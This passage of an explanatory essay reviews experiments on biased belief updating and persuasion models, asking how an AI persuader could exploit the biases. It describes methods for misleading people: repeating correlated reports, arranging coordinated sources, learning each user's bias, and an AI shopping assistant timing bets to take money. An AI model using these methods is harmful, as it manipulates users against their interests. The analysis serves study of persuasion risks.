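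The explanation applies only when people know which way the evidence points. If they are unsure of its direction as well as its strength, Augenblick and colleagues expect them to react less and generally to underinfer. This condition matters for persuasion because the direction of a persuader's argument is usually obvious, while its strength is hard to judge.

### More possibilities, and questions about the future

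Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, extended the unusually simple two-bag task by giving 3,856 people between two and eleven bags that a ball might have come from. With two equally likely bags, people generally underreacted, as in earlier work. With three, most overreacted, and both the share of people who overreacted and the size of the error kept growing up to eleven bags.

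Attention seems to be the main reason people overreact when there are several possibilities. Suppose a ball is drawn from one of five equally likely bags, which contain 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 red balls out of 100. If the ball is red, the chance that it came from the reddest bag should rise only from 20% to 28%. But that bag best fits a red ball, so people concentrate on it and give it too much weight. When Ba and colleagues limited people's attention further, people overreacted more. When the researchers designed the task so that no bag stood out as the best fit, people underreacted on average, even with five bags.

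The same study found that people overreact to surprising evidence and underreact to evidence that supports what they already think likely. This seems to conflict with studies that Benjamin reviews, in which people draw stronger conclusions from evidence that agrees with their current belief. He conjectures that this bias is stronger than base-rate neglect when the prior is near 50% and weaker when the prior is extreme. Nobody had tested the two together when he wrote.

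How people update also depends on how the question is worded. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) told 279 people about a firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with a lot of random variation. After seeing one month's growth, participants were asked how likely the firm was to be good and, in a separate part of the experiment, how much they expected the price to grow the next month.

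The two answers should be the same number. Someone who thinks the firm has a 40% chance of being good should expect growth of 40. Yet the answers differed widely:

| Question | Average update | Answers that underreacted | Answers that overreacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the firm good? | 14.6 | 60.5% | 24.2% |
| What will growth be next month? | 31.9 | 40.2% | 53.3% |
| Correct update for both | 23.4 | | |

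Of the forecasts, 21% were 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if the news had revealed for certain what kind of firm it was. Another 12% repeated the month's growth figure. Reminding people of their answer to the first question while they worked on the second made little difference.

The gap between forecasts and inferences is more robust than the overreaction in forecasts. Forecasts no longer overreacted on average when Fan and colleagues excluded answers that were outside the sensible range or moved in the wrong direction. Nor did they overreact on average in a version with 140 people in which the price could only go up or down. In both cases, forecasts still moved more than inferences. The gap disappeared when the forecast question was reworded to look less like the price information. In a study of persuasion, the same participant may therefore seem hard to move when asked whether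 a policy works but easily led when asked what it will achieve.

The direction of the error may not follow a single rule. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that the strength of a message depends on several features of the situation, and that people start from a guess based on experience and adjust it only for the features they notice. People who overlook one feature overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, while those who overlook several can overreact to both. The paper's experiments support this account, so the crossover at 0.64 or 0.68 is best read as specific to those card decks.

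### Repeated evidence and missing evidence

In all the experiments above, participants saw the evidence directly and knew that nobody had filtered it. People who get their information from others also have to consider where it came from and what was left out.

Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied how people handle correlated information in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown number from the readings of four equally reliable computers. One group saw all four readings. Another saw computer A's reading and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. The second group had just as much information, since doubling an average and subtracting A recovers the other reading. But anyone who averages the four figures shown gives A a weight of five eighths instead of one quarter. If A reads 200 and the others read 100, the estimate is 162.5 instead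 of 125.

Many participants failed to correct for the overlap, although others did. Most of them could do the arithmetic, but many did not notice that there was a problem to solve. Their answers improved a great deal when the experimenters drew attention to the separate underlying readings.

People also often fail to account for missing evidence. Benjamin cites earlier work in psychology that found people tend to treat whatever sample they see as representative. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), Enke had participants estimate an average when the numbers they saw had been selected to agree with their own first guess. Participants knew the selection rule and could have corrected for it, but a substantial fraction just averaged the numbers they saw. Further tests suggested that many of these people never thought about the missing numbers.

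*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) replaced that fixed filter with a self-interested person. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver earned more for guessing the number accurately, and the sender earned more when the receiver's guess was higher.

In theory, a sender should gain nothing by staying silent. A sender with a 5, the highest number, will reveal it, so silence implies 4 or less. A sender with a 4 will then reveal that too, and so on until silence can only mean a 1. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and kept quiet about lower ones, and receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. The receivers knew that the sender wanted a high guess but still weren't suspicious enough. They did better when they got feedback after every round, which readers of persuasive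 messages seldom get.

### Good news and bad news

People might also update more readily towards what they want to believe. Markus Möbius and colleagues gave participants an intelligence test and then several noisy signals about whether they had scored in the top half. The estimated β was 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad news. When the signals were about a robot's score instead, the asymmetry disappeared.

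Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people respond more to good news than to bad. Of the economics papers Benjamin reviews, three found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news in at least some conditions, and five found no difference. Psychologists, who usually ask about the risk of misfortunes such as car theft or disease, almost always find that good news has more effect. Benjamin calls the evidence as a whole confusing and found no explanation for it. A bias towards good news is therefore a less reliable basis than underinference or base-rate neglect for predicting what a flattering persuader could do.

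### How much people differ

An average β of 0.5 might mean that everyone updates half as far as Bayes' rule implies, or that half of the participants follow Bayes' rule and the others ignore the signal. In several studies Benjamin reviews, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer at all after a signal, but some of these studies still found underinference among the rest.

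In the first experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, which used cards, nearly all participants updated their beliefs in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did worse on a short test of careful reasoning were less sensitive to the strength of the evidence, as were those whose answers were more erratic. In the second experiment, participants who said they were less certain of their answers also seemed less sensitive, though that result was weaker.

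### Do money and practice help?

In the pooled estimates, paying people for accuracy brings β closer to 1, but not all the way. Payment doesn't seem to reduce base-rate neglect, since the estimate of α is lower in the paid experiments. Those experiments also differed from the unpaid ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that payment makes the neglect worse.

Practice usually reduces the errors without removing them. In both card experiments, Augenblick and colleagues found that people became more sensitive to signal strength in later rounds. Feedback has had mixed results. In one early study, 200 rounds of feedback produced no detectable learning, except perhaps at the start. In another, participants who heard the correct probability after each of 60 problems stopped underinferring, mostly within the first ten. But when they moved on to a kind of problem that beginners tend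 to get right, they overinferred, because they had learned to give more extreme answers rather than to weigh evidence better.

Thorough training may help more. Students who had 114 hours of lectures and exercises on probability came much closer to Bayes' rule than untrained students, although the published results are too sparse to establish whether any bias remained. Few chatbot users will have had that much training.

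### From urns to conversations

The errors are smaller in some settings and larger in others. Benjamin describes an experiment in which accounting students underinferred less when the problem was about accounting than when it was abstract. In another, base-rate neglect in an experimental market was stronger when participants traded shares than when they bet on balls and urns. Some biases shrink when a problem gives frequencies, such as 95 people out of 10,000, instead of probabilities. Many of the participants were students, who tend to be less biased than people with less education, so the estimates may understate the general public's errors.

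Some critics argue that the urn task misleads people. Everyday evidence often overlaps, so people who discount each new piece may be following a habit that works well outside the laboratory. Benjamin accepts that people bring such expectations to experiments but doubts that they explain all the errors, since many also appear with coin flips, which everybody understands.

The basketball experiment comes closest to ordinary judgement, because the fans had to work out for themselves how much each event meant. But nobody chose the events to influence the fans, whereas an AI system in a conversation selects the facts, decides how often to repeat them and can answer objections. Correlation neglect and selection neglect are therefore probably more relevant than the exact value of β, but the experiments on them used numbers on a screen rather than arguments.

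Estimating β is also a problem because it requires the message's likelihood ratio, which nobody can calculate for a paragraph of persuasive prose. The movement test that Augenblick and colleagues applied to betting markets doesn't need that ratio. But like the cap, the test holds only on average, so a researcher would have to follow people's beliefs across many different questions.

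## Which biases loosen the cap, and which tighten it?

The prosecutor can win more convictions than he could from a Bayesian judge if the judge reads too much into evidence or gives too little weight to how few defendants are guilty. He wins fewer if the judge reads too little into evidence. He can calculate the size of each effect in advance because these biases shift the judge's belief predictably.

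### Distortion functions

De Clippel and Zhang describe a biased receiver as if she updated in two steps. She works out the correct posterior, q, by Bayes' rule, and then swaps it for another belief, D(q), where D is her distortion function. She doesn't have to think this way. It is enough that someone who knows her prior and the correct posterior can say what she will end up believing. For example, a conservative judge who puts a weight of 0.25 on her prior of 0.3 has

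D(q) = 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × q

Evidence that should bring her to 50% therefore brings her only to 45%.

The correct posteriors still average to the prior, whatever her bias, because they depend only on the prior and the signal. If D never sends two correct posteriors to the same belief, it has an inverse, D⁻¹, which recovers the correct posterior from her actual one. The cap then becomes

Σ P(message) × D⁻¹(her posterior) = prior

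This distorted cap restricts the sender as firmly as the original one does. The receiver's beliefs may average to something other than the prior, but only within limits that D sets.

Concavification still works because the sender is still choosing among sets of correct posteriors that average to the prior. Only his payoff from each posterior has changed. The height of the payoff curve at q is now what he gets when the receiver acts on D(q), and he concavifies this curve as before. For the conservative judge, the curve's step from acquittal to conviction moves from 0.5 to about 0.57.

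An updating rule has a distortion function if the receiver's belief after a message depends only on her prior and on the message's relative likelihood across states. For example, a report that is twice as likely for guilty defendants as for innocent ones must have the same effect whether the two probabilities are 80% and 40% or 8% and 4%, and regardless of which other reports were possible. Conservatism and the Grether model meet this condition, as do rules that pull every belief towards a fixed favoured belief, some models of motivated reasoning, and treating small probabilities as larger than they are.

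Other updating rules, including correlation neglect, do not meet this condition. A receiver who stops paying attention when a signal has too many possible messages fails it because her reaction to one message depends on how many others were possible. Someone who sometimes misreads unwelcome evidence as welcome also fails it, because the same evidence can leave her with either of two beliefs.

### The prosecutor and the biased judge

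In the table, as before, 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor knows the judge's bias and chooses the investigation most likely to get a conviction given that bias.

| Judge | Correct posterior needed to convict | Conviction rate | Her average belief in guilt | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 60% | 0.30 | 70% |
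| Conservative (weight of 0.25 on the prior) | 57% | 53% | 0.30 | 77% |
| Underinference (β = 0.5) | 70% | 43% | 0.21 | 87% |
| Overinference (β = 2) | 40% | 76% | 0.38 | 54% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.6) | 42% | 72% | 0.36 | 58% |

In every row the prosecutor returns message g for all the guilty defendants and for some share x of the innocent ones. The likelihood ratio of g is then 1/x. In the Grether model, the judge's odds of guilt after g are

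(1/x)^β × (3/7)^α

She convicts if these odds are at least 1, so the largest share of innocent defendants he can get convicted is x = (3/7)^(α/β), and

conviction rate = 0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)^(α/β)

With α at 1, the conviction rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, or 76%, when β is 2, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.18, or 43%, when β is 0.5. Only innocent defendants get message i, and this judge is certain of innocence when she sees it, so her average belief in guilt is half the conviction rate.

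For other priors and thresholds, as long as the judge would not convict without evidence,

x = [(prior odds)^α ÷ required odds]^(1/β)

When α is 1, this is the Bayesian limit on false claims raised to the power 1/β. Demanding strong proof protects a judge who overinfers much less than it protects a Bayesian. If the judge requires 90% certainty, the Bayesian limit is one innocent defendant in 21, but it rises to more than one in five when β is 2 and falls to one in 441 when β is 0.5.

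At the 50% threshold, only the ratio of α to β matters. Base-rate neglect and underinference have opposite effects, and the judge is easier to persuade than a Bayesian only if α is smaller than β. α was larger than β in all three of Benjamin's pooled sets of experiments that estimated both numbers. Those estimates imply conviction rates of 36%, 47% and 57%. The formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card experiments also gives about 57%. These figures suggest the average participant would be somewhat harder to persuade than a Bayesian. But if a single piece of evidence had the β of 0.86 that Benjamin found for paid participants, and α were 0.6, the rate would be 69%. Nobody has estimated both numbers for people hearing arguments, so they could be easier or harder to persuade than a Bayesian.

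The last column matters more to the defendants. The Bayesian judge is right 70% of the time, no more often than if she had acquitted everyone. The conservative and underinferring judges are right more often because the prosecutor has to bring them stronger evidence. The overinferring judge and the one who neglects base rates would be right more often if they ignored him.

### Spreading falsehoods thinly

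Overinference can also change which falsehoods the sender tells. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) works through a three-state case that fits a court where, of every seven defendants, one is guilty, three are borderline and three are plainly innocent. Convicting a guilty defendant does as much good as convicting an innocent one does harm, and convicting a borderline one does half that harm.

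With a Bayesian judge, the prosecutor returns g for all the guilty defendants, two thirds of the borderline ones and none of the innocent, and so convicts three in seven defendants. When β is 2, he also returns g for a third of the innocent, and convicts four in seven. This judge in effect squares each likelihood, so she treats a one-in-three chance of g as one in nine. Because she gives so little weight to small chances of a false message, the prosecutor does best to spread his false messages over every kind of defendant. When β is 1 or less, he concentrates them on the cases where they least damage his credibility. Dominiak and colleagues find that distorting the prior does not change the form of the best signal in this way.

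De Clippel and Zhang find that when there are three or more states and β is not 1, a sender may do worse by replacing his messages with recommended actions, which never hurts him if the receiver is Bayesian. Two messages that would each persuade the receiver to take the same action can fail to persuade her once he merges them into one.

### Raising the average belief

The underinferring judge's average belief falls to 0.21, but underinference doesn't always lower average belief. The prosecutor gains nothing by raising belief beyond the threshold, or by raising it without reaching the threshold. A charity whose donations rise in proportion to donors' belief in its cause would choose a different signal.

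Applying concavification to D itself gives the highest average belief a sender can produce. With a prior of 0.3, this is about 0.42 when β is 2 and about 0.36 when β is 0.5, both above the prior. To reach 0.36, the sender provides conclusive proof in 24% of cases and, in the rest, evidence that should lower the receiver's belief to 8%. She accepts the proof in full, because in the Grether model no value of β weakens evidence that rules a state out. But she underreacts to the unfavourable evidence, so her belief falls only to 16%. Her average belief is therefore 0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.16, or about 0.36. Underinference can thus help a sender who gains from every increase in belief, even though it hinders one who has to get the receiver over a threshold.

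Conservatism is the only bias in the table that preserves the original cap. A conservative receiver's belief is a fixed mixture of the prior and the correct posterior, and since correct posteriors average to the prior, her beliefs do too. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) also shows that a single message can't push her probability for any state below her prior for that state multiplied by the weight she puts on the prior. The conservative judge in the table therefore never puts guilt below 7.5% or innocence below 17.5%. Her belief in guilt can't exceed 82.5%, so if she required 90% certainty to convict, she would acquit even after conclusive proof of guilt.

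Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, give the general condition for this kind of receiver. Persuasion is possible only if the weight she puts on the evidence is at least

(threshold − prior) / (1 − prior)

For a judge with a threshold of 0.5 and a prior of 0.3, that is about 29%. Pan and colleagues suggest that people may discount advice from algorithms in this way, treating it as only partly credible. If so, this distrust would limit an AI persuader but would also stop people from accepting good advice.

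### Empty messages

An empty message is one that is equally likely in every state, such as a report that the investigation is continuing. It gives a Bayesian no reason to change her mind, and neither conservatism nor a different β changes that. But a receiver who neglects base rates discounts her prior every time she updates, even when she has learned nothing. After an empty message her odds are

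1^β × (prior odds)^α = (prior odds)^α

When α is 0.6, an uninformative signal raises the judge's belief in guilt from 30% to 38%. An uninformative test would raise a patient's estimate of her chance of having a disease from 1% to about 6%. Kobayashi (2025) points out in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that the belief always moves towards 50%. This shift can only help a sender who wants the less likely state to seem more likely. If the receiver already thinks the sender's claim is probable, the sender would do better to say nothing.

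De Clippel and Zhang distinguish between sending an empty message and sending no message, which have the same effect on a Bayesian. For example, a non-Bayesian parent who puts a medicine's risk at 1%, and would refuse it at 5%, might refuse it just because someone raised the subject.

It isn't clear that real people behave this way. When Augenblick and colleagues used identical decks, almost nobody's answer moved, but this doesn't settle the question because participants started at 50%, where base-rate neglect also predicts no movement. A better test would start from a low prior and use a message that participants could see was worthless. They might then keep their prior, in which case the formula would describe only how they treat real evidence.

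### When a sender prefers a conservative receiver

A sender like the prosecutor, whose payoff does not depend on the state, never does better with a more conservative receiver. He can produce any set of beliefs in a less conservative receiver that he could produce in a more conservative one, so conservatism only narrows his options.

That argument fails if the sender also cares about the truth. De Clippel and Zhang illustrate this with a manager who must decide whether to launch a venture and, if so, whether to put Abe or Bob in charge. The venture is equally likely to go well or badly. Abe gathers the evidence for her. If he gets the job, he gains 1 when the venture goes well and loses 2 when it goes badly, and the manager's interests match his. Bob would magnify both gains and losses, so she prefers him once she is more than 80% confident of success.

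Abe would happily reveal everything if Bob weren't available. As it is, he mustn't make a good venture look too good. With a Bayesian manager, his best signal leaves her at 80% five times in eight and certain of failure the rest of the time. His expected payoff is

5/8 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) = 0.25

Now suppose the manager puts a tenth of the weight on her prior. Evidence that should bring her belief to 83% brings it only to 80%, so Abe can give her more accurate evidence without losing the job to Bob. The venture goes ahead three times in five, and his expected payoff rises to 0.30. The manager also gains, because she launches a bad venture one time in ten instead of one in eight.

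### Why no general ranking exists

De Clippel and Zhang prove that such reversals are possible for any two different updating rules whose distortion functions have inverses, even if one of them is Bayes' rule. Some sender does better against the first rule, and another does better against the second.

The proof relies on the same belief corresponding to different correct posteriors under the two updating rules. When a judge believes that guilt is 50% likely, the correct probability is 50% if she is Bayesian but only about 40% if she has a β of 2. Suppose each judge acts only at a belief of exactly 50%, and the sender gains 1 if she acts when the defendant is guilty and loses 0.8 if she acts when he is innocent. The sender then expects to gain 0.1 when the Bayesian acts but to lose about 0.09 when the other judge does, so he would rather not persuade the second judge. A sender who gains from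 the action when the defendant is innocent could instead prefer to persuade the second judge and not the Bayesian.

This obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because few real decisions depend on holding one exact belief. Rankings do exist for narrower kinds of sender, as with conservatism when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. But even among those senders, underinference helps some and hurts others. The prosecutor would rather face a Bayesian than a judge with a β of 0.5, while the charity would rather face a donor who underinfers. Whether biased people are easier to persuade than Bayesians therefore depends on what the sender wants.

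### A bias that helps the buyer

A bias can also protect the person who has it. De Clippel and Zhang consider a firm that decides what to reveal to a single buyer about its product. The product's value to her is between 0 and 1, and neither side knows it at the start. She buys if she expects the product to be worth at least as much as her best alternative.

Suppose every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the alternative is worth 0.7. The firm does best to reveal only whether the value is above some cutoff. For a Bayesian buyer it sets the cutoff at 0.4, because products above 0.4 are worth 0.7 on average, which is just enough to make her buy. She buys 60% of the time, and half of those purchases are worse than the alternative. On average she gets 0.7, the same as if the product didn't exist.

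Now give her a bias against the product, so that her belief is always one fifth a fixed suspicion that it is worth 0.1 and four fifths the correct posterior. The firm has to raise its cutoff to 0.7 to sell to her:

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.7

Here 0.85 is the average value of products above the new cutoff. She now buys exactly when the product is better than the alternative, and averages 0.745, as much as she would get with full information. If she had the opposite bias, a fixed belief that the product is worth 0.9, the firm could lower its cutoff to 0.3 and she would average 0.665, less than if she had ignored the product. If she put half the weight on that belief, even a message with no information would make her buy.

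More suspicion helps the buyer only until the weight on the suspicious belief reaches one fifth. Above that, her payoff falls, and above one third she never buys, which returns her payoff to 0.7. Her suspicion also helps her only because the firm knows about it. If the firm kept the cutoff at 0.4, she would refuse to buy and gain nothing.

### Learning someone's bias

A sender who doesn't know the receiver's bias can often learn it by watching what she does. Pan and colleagues model a sender who repeatedly tries to persuade a conservative receiver and sees only her actions. One of their examples is an online marketplace that warns merchants about possibly fraudulent orders. Some merchants take these warnings more seriously than others.

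The prosecutor loses a few convictions if his evidence is slightly stronger than the judge requires, but all of them if it is slightly too weak. Pan and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with evidence that is certain to be strong enough and weakens it in small steps until she refuses to convict. It then returns to the last level that worked and repeats the process with much smaller steps. Over T rounds, the total loss compared with a sender who knew her bias from the start grows only in proportion to log log T, which hardly rises even over millions of rounds, and no method can improve on that rate. The result assumes that her bias stays fixed. It would be harder to learn if she became warier over time.

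The receiver may gain or lose when the sender learns her bias. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a receiver who puts a weight of 0.2 on the evidence gets an expected payoff of 1/3 from a sender who knows this and 0 from one who thinks she is Bayesian. With a weight of 1/3, she gets 0.25 from the informed sender and 0.30 from the uninformed one.

A sender can gain a good deal from knowing how people update, particularly if they differ. Suppose half of all judges have a β of 2 and half have a β of 0.5. De Clippel and Zhang show that a sender who can't tell which kind he faces should average the two payoff curves and concavify the result. Here the prosecutor should bring evidence strong enough to persuade the sceptical judges, those with a β of 0.5, and he convicts 43% of defendants in every court. If he can tell the judges apart, he still convicts 43% in front of the sceptical ones but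 76% in front of the others, or 59% overall. A television advertiser is like the prosecutor who can't tell the judges apart, and a chatbot that remembers how each user responded to earlier advice could be like the one who can.

### Bets that exploit overreaction

So far the receiver's options have been fixed and the sender has controlled only her information. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which a hostile principal chooses her options but not the signal. He shares her prior and knows both the signal and how she updates, but he doesn't see which message she gets. After she has seen it, he offers her a set of bets, and she may take one or decline them all.

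If the receiver overreacts to any message, so that her posterior is further from her prior than it should be, the principal can make her expected loss as large as he likes. If she underreacts or reacts correctly to every message, he can't make her lose anything on average.

A single bet shows how overreaction costs her. Suppose a claim has a prior of 50%, and the signal gives the right answer 60% of the time. After a favourable message the correct posterior is 60%, but with a β of 2 her odds are (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, which puts her at about 69%. The principal offers a bet that pays her $35 if the claim is true and costs her $65 if it is false, so it breaks even at 65%. Her calculation and the correct one are

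0.69 × 35 − 0.31 × 65 ≈ +$4

0.60 × 35 − 0.40 × 65 = −$5

She accepts the bet after a favourable message, losing $5 on average, and declines after an unfavourable one, so the principal doesn't need to know which message she got. No Bayesian would take this bet after either message. If the principal multiplies both amounts by a thousand, her expected loss is $5,000 each time she accepts.

The loss is unlimited only because the stakes are unlimited. A real person would eventually run out of money or become cautious. Whether the person loses anything at all matters more, and that doesn't depend on large stakes.

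Underreaction is safe because an underreactor's belief lies between the prior and the correct posterior. If she takes a bet that she should have refused, it must also have looked good at the prior, so it is a good bet on average across the messages. She declines it only after messages that make it look bad to her, and it really is bad after those messages, so she can't lose overall. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend the proof from one bet to any number of bets.

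The proof also applies to persuasion. Convicting a defendant is like taking a bet that pays if he is guilty and loses the same amount if he is innocent, while acquitting is like declining it. A judge who always underreacts therefore does at least as well, on average, as if she had acquitted everyone, whatever investigation the prosecutor designs. Pan and colleagues prove the same result for conservative receivers more directly.

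Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that underreaction may be so common in experiments because it is safer. But few people could rely on it for protection, since it protects only those who never overreact. Someone who neglects base rates overreacts to messages that carry no information. A Bayesian with the wrong prior also overreacts to some messages when judged against the right one. If people overreact to weak evidence, as Augenblick and colleagues found, a hostile principal could exploit them whenever the evidence is weak, even if they underreact to strong evidence.

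Unlike this principal, a persuader chooses the signal and usually can't change the receiver's options. An AI shopping assistant could control both the signal and the offer. Choosing the signal wouldn't help it against someone who always underreacts, because the theorem holds for every signal, as long as she knows which one the assistant is using. But the theorem also assumes that the principal doesn't know what the receiver has just been told, and the assistant does know.

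Suppose a receiver with a β of 0.5 faces the same claim and signal. After an unfavourable message, the correct posterior is 40%, but hers is 45%. A bet that wins $57 if the claim is true and loses $43 if it is false looks good to her, but it costs her $3 on average. After a favourable message, the same bet gains her $17 on average, so she gains overall if the principal has to offer it without knowing the message. An assistant that offered the bet only after an unfavourable message would take an average of $3 from her each time, unless she treated the offer as a warning.

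## Can repeated or coordinated messages remove the cap?

Coordinated messages can remove the cap if the receiver treats them as independent and the sender can send enough of them. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, proved that such a sender can lead the receiver to almost any belief the sender chooses, whatever the truth is. A receiver's fixed β or α loosens the cap by a set amount, whereas the effect of correlation neglect depends on how many messages the sender decides to send.

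The receiver in this model updates by Bayes' rule and knows exactly how accurate each source is. Her only mistake is to assume that the sources err independently of each other.

### Repeating one message

Suppose the prosecutor orders a forensic test that returns g for every guilty defendant and for 92% of innocent ones. The test is nearly worthless, since g should raise the judge's belief in guilt only from 30% to 32%. But he has ten laboratories report the same result, and she believes that each ran its own test. She therefore counts the likelihood ratio of g once for each report, and after m reports she has

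posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^m

After ten reports her odds reach 1, and she convicts. The formula is the Grether model with α at 1 and β at m, so repeating a message m times has the same effect as facing a judge with a β of m. The conviction rates follow from the formula for overinference:

| Reports of one test | Convictions if she requires 50% certainty | Convictions if she requires 99% certainty |
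|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 76% | 35% |
| 10 | 94% | 71% |
| 100 | 99% | 96% |

In the bottom right-hand case, her average belief in guilt is about 95%, although only 30% of defendants are guilty. Levy and colleagues prove that a sender can use copies to bring the receiver to any one target belief, whatever the true state, with probability approaching one. With more copies, each message can be weaker, and the sender can send a very weak message almost as often when it is false as when it is true.

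Underinference gives the judge little protection against repetition. If her β is 0.5 and she counts copies as separate evidence, two copies move her as much as one message should, and a third makes her overinfer.

### Misleading someone whatever the truth is

The prosecutor wants the same belief in every case, so copying is enough for him. A sender who wants the receiver to believe the opposite of the truth needs a more elaborate plan. Levy and colleagues use an example with two equally likely states. The receiver takes one action if she is at least two-thirds sure of the first state, another if she is at least two-thirds sure of the second, and a neutral one otherwise.

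Suppose the receiver is an investor, and the two states are that a share will rise or that it will fall. She buys if she thinks a rise is at least two-thirds likely, sells if she thinks a fall is at least that likely, and otherwise does nothing. The sender wants her to buy shares that will fall and sell shares that will rise.

The listener acts on a single source only if it is right at least two thirds of the time, so the persuader makes it exactly that accurate and misleads her a third of the time. If she treats two copies of one message as independent evidence, the source needs to be right only 59% of the time, and he misleads her 41% of the time. More copies let him use an even less accurate source, but he can never mislead her half the time, because any source she follows has to be right more often than it is wrong.

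He gets past this limit by making the sources disagree. Suppose he has three sources, each right two thirds of the time. When a share will rise, half the time all three predict a rise, and half the time two predict a fall and one predicts a rise. When it will fall, he does the reverse. Each source is still right two thirds of the time, but the investor follows the majority, so he now misleads her half the time. The correct minority prediction doesn't change her decision, but it counts towards that source's accuracy.

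The same bookkeeping works for any number of messages. If each source is right with probability a, it can be wrong only 1 − a of the time. Let w be the share of wrong messages in each misleading set, and suppose that every message is right the rest of the time. Then

chance of misleading her = (1 − a) / w

With pure copying, w is 1, so the chance is below one half. When there are many weak sources, a and w can both be close to one half, and the chance approaches 1. Levy and colleagues work out the cases in the first four rows of this table, and the last two rows apply the same method to more messages.

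| Messages | How often each is right | Wrong messages in a misleading set | How often he misleads her | Her average belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1 | 33% | 56% |
| 2 | 59% | 2 | 41% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 2 | 50% | 61% |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 67% | 53% |
| 100 | 53% | 53 | 89% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 5,009 | 98% | 34% |

Small majorities are enough because she expects little variation. If a share will rise and a hundred independent sources are each right 53% of the time, about 53 of them should predict a rise. If only 47 do, she thinks a fall is twice as likely as a rise. The majority he needs grows only with the square root of the number of messages, so it shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the total.

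In the last two rows, her average belief in the truth is below 50%, which can't happen to a Bayesian who knows the signal. Her belief that the share will rise still averages 50% across all shares, because errors in one direction cancel those in the other. The average-belief cap doesn't protect her, even though it holds exactly in every row of the table.

She also couldn't discover the plan by checking each source's record, because each is as accurate as she thinks. She would have to compare the sources with each other. If she did, she could work out the truth every time, because each combination of messages in the plan occurs in only one state.

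The full theorem covers any finite number of states. The sender picks a target belief for each state. He can then bring the receiver's belief as close as he likes to the target for the actual state, with a probability that approaches one as the number of messages grows. Under mild conditions on the payoffs, this full manipulation also brings his payoff as close as he likes to the best he could get by choosing her beliefs directly. Levy and colleagues point out that a sender can't do this to a receiver whose only fault is a wrong prior.

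### Media owners and campaigns

In an earlier working paper, subtitled *Media Power via Correlation of News Content*, Levy and colleagues apply the idea to an owner of several news outlets whose readers understand each outlet separately. The owner does best by publishing bad news in all the outlets at once and good news in different outlets at different times. Each outlet must carry some bad news to remain as informative as its readers think it is, and publishing it everywhere at once limits it to fewer occasions. The owner's power increases with the number of outlets.

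*Polarized extremes and the confused centre* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2021) models rival political campaigns that target voters with correlation neglect. In the model, competition further polarises voters with extreme views. It makes moderates' votes more variable but improves the quality of their decisions.

### What if the receiver only partly neglects correlation?

Levy and colleagues describe their result as a worst case because the receiver ignores all correlation between messages, and the sender can commit to any plan and send as many messages as he likes. They leave partial neglect, where the receiver accounts for some of the correlation, to future work, but the courtroom arithmetic gives some idea of its effect.

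Suppose the judge counts the first report in full and each further report at a tenth of its value. A hundred reports then count as about eleven, and the prosecutor still convicts 95% of defendants. A proportional discount only makes him send more reports. If she instead refused to count any result more than three times, he could never convict more than 83%, however many laboratories he used.

In *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, Levy and Razin model people who know that sources may be correlated but not by how much, and who consider a limited range of possibilities. The conclusions such a person considers depend only on the naive reading of the evidence and on how much correlation she allows for. A judge who suspects that coordination has inflated the odds up to tenfold would convict only when the naive odds reach 10 to 1. With a hundred reports,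 she would still convict 98% of defendants. Her suspicion would have to grow with the number of reports to prevent this.

Enke and Zimmermann found that participants differed substantially in how far they double-counted, and a mixed audience can restrain a sender who can't tell its members apart. Judges who realise that ten reports describe one weak test will acquit. The prosecutor can use a single stronger test that gets 60% of defendants convicted in every court, or he can use endless copies of the weak test's report, which get nearly everyone convicted but only by naive judges. Copying is better for him only if more than 60% of judges are naive. The plan against the investor is riskier still, because it reveals the truth to anyone who understands the plan.

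### People who average instead of multiplying

Some people may combine messages in a way that leaves the cap intact. Suppose the judge works out what she should believe after each message on its own and then takes the average. Each of those beliefs, q₁ to q_m, averages to her prior, p, so the average of them does too:

average of (q₁ + … + q_m)/m = (p + … + p)/m = p

The calculation doesn't depend on how the messages are correlated, and the result about true claims still holds for the same reason. Ten reports of the weak test leave this judge at 32%, just as one report would. The averaging that protects her also makes her underreact when evidence really is independent. If ten independent sources that are each right 60% of the time all agree, someone who started at 50% should be 98% sure, but a judge who averages reaches only 60%.

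The receiver's protection depends on knowing how accurate each message is after the sender has decided what to repeat. If the sender waits for the results and repeats only the favourable ones, the receiver gives those too much weight, and the cap can fail again.

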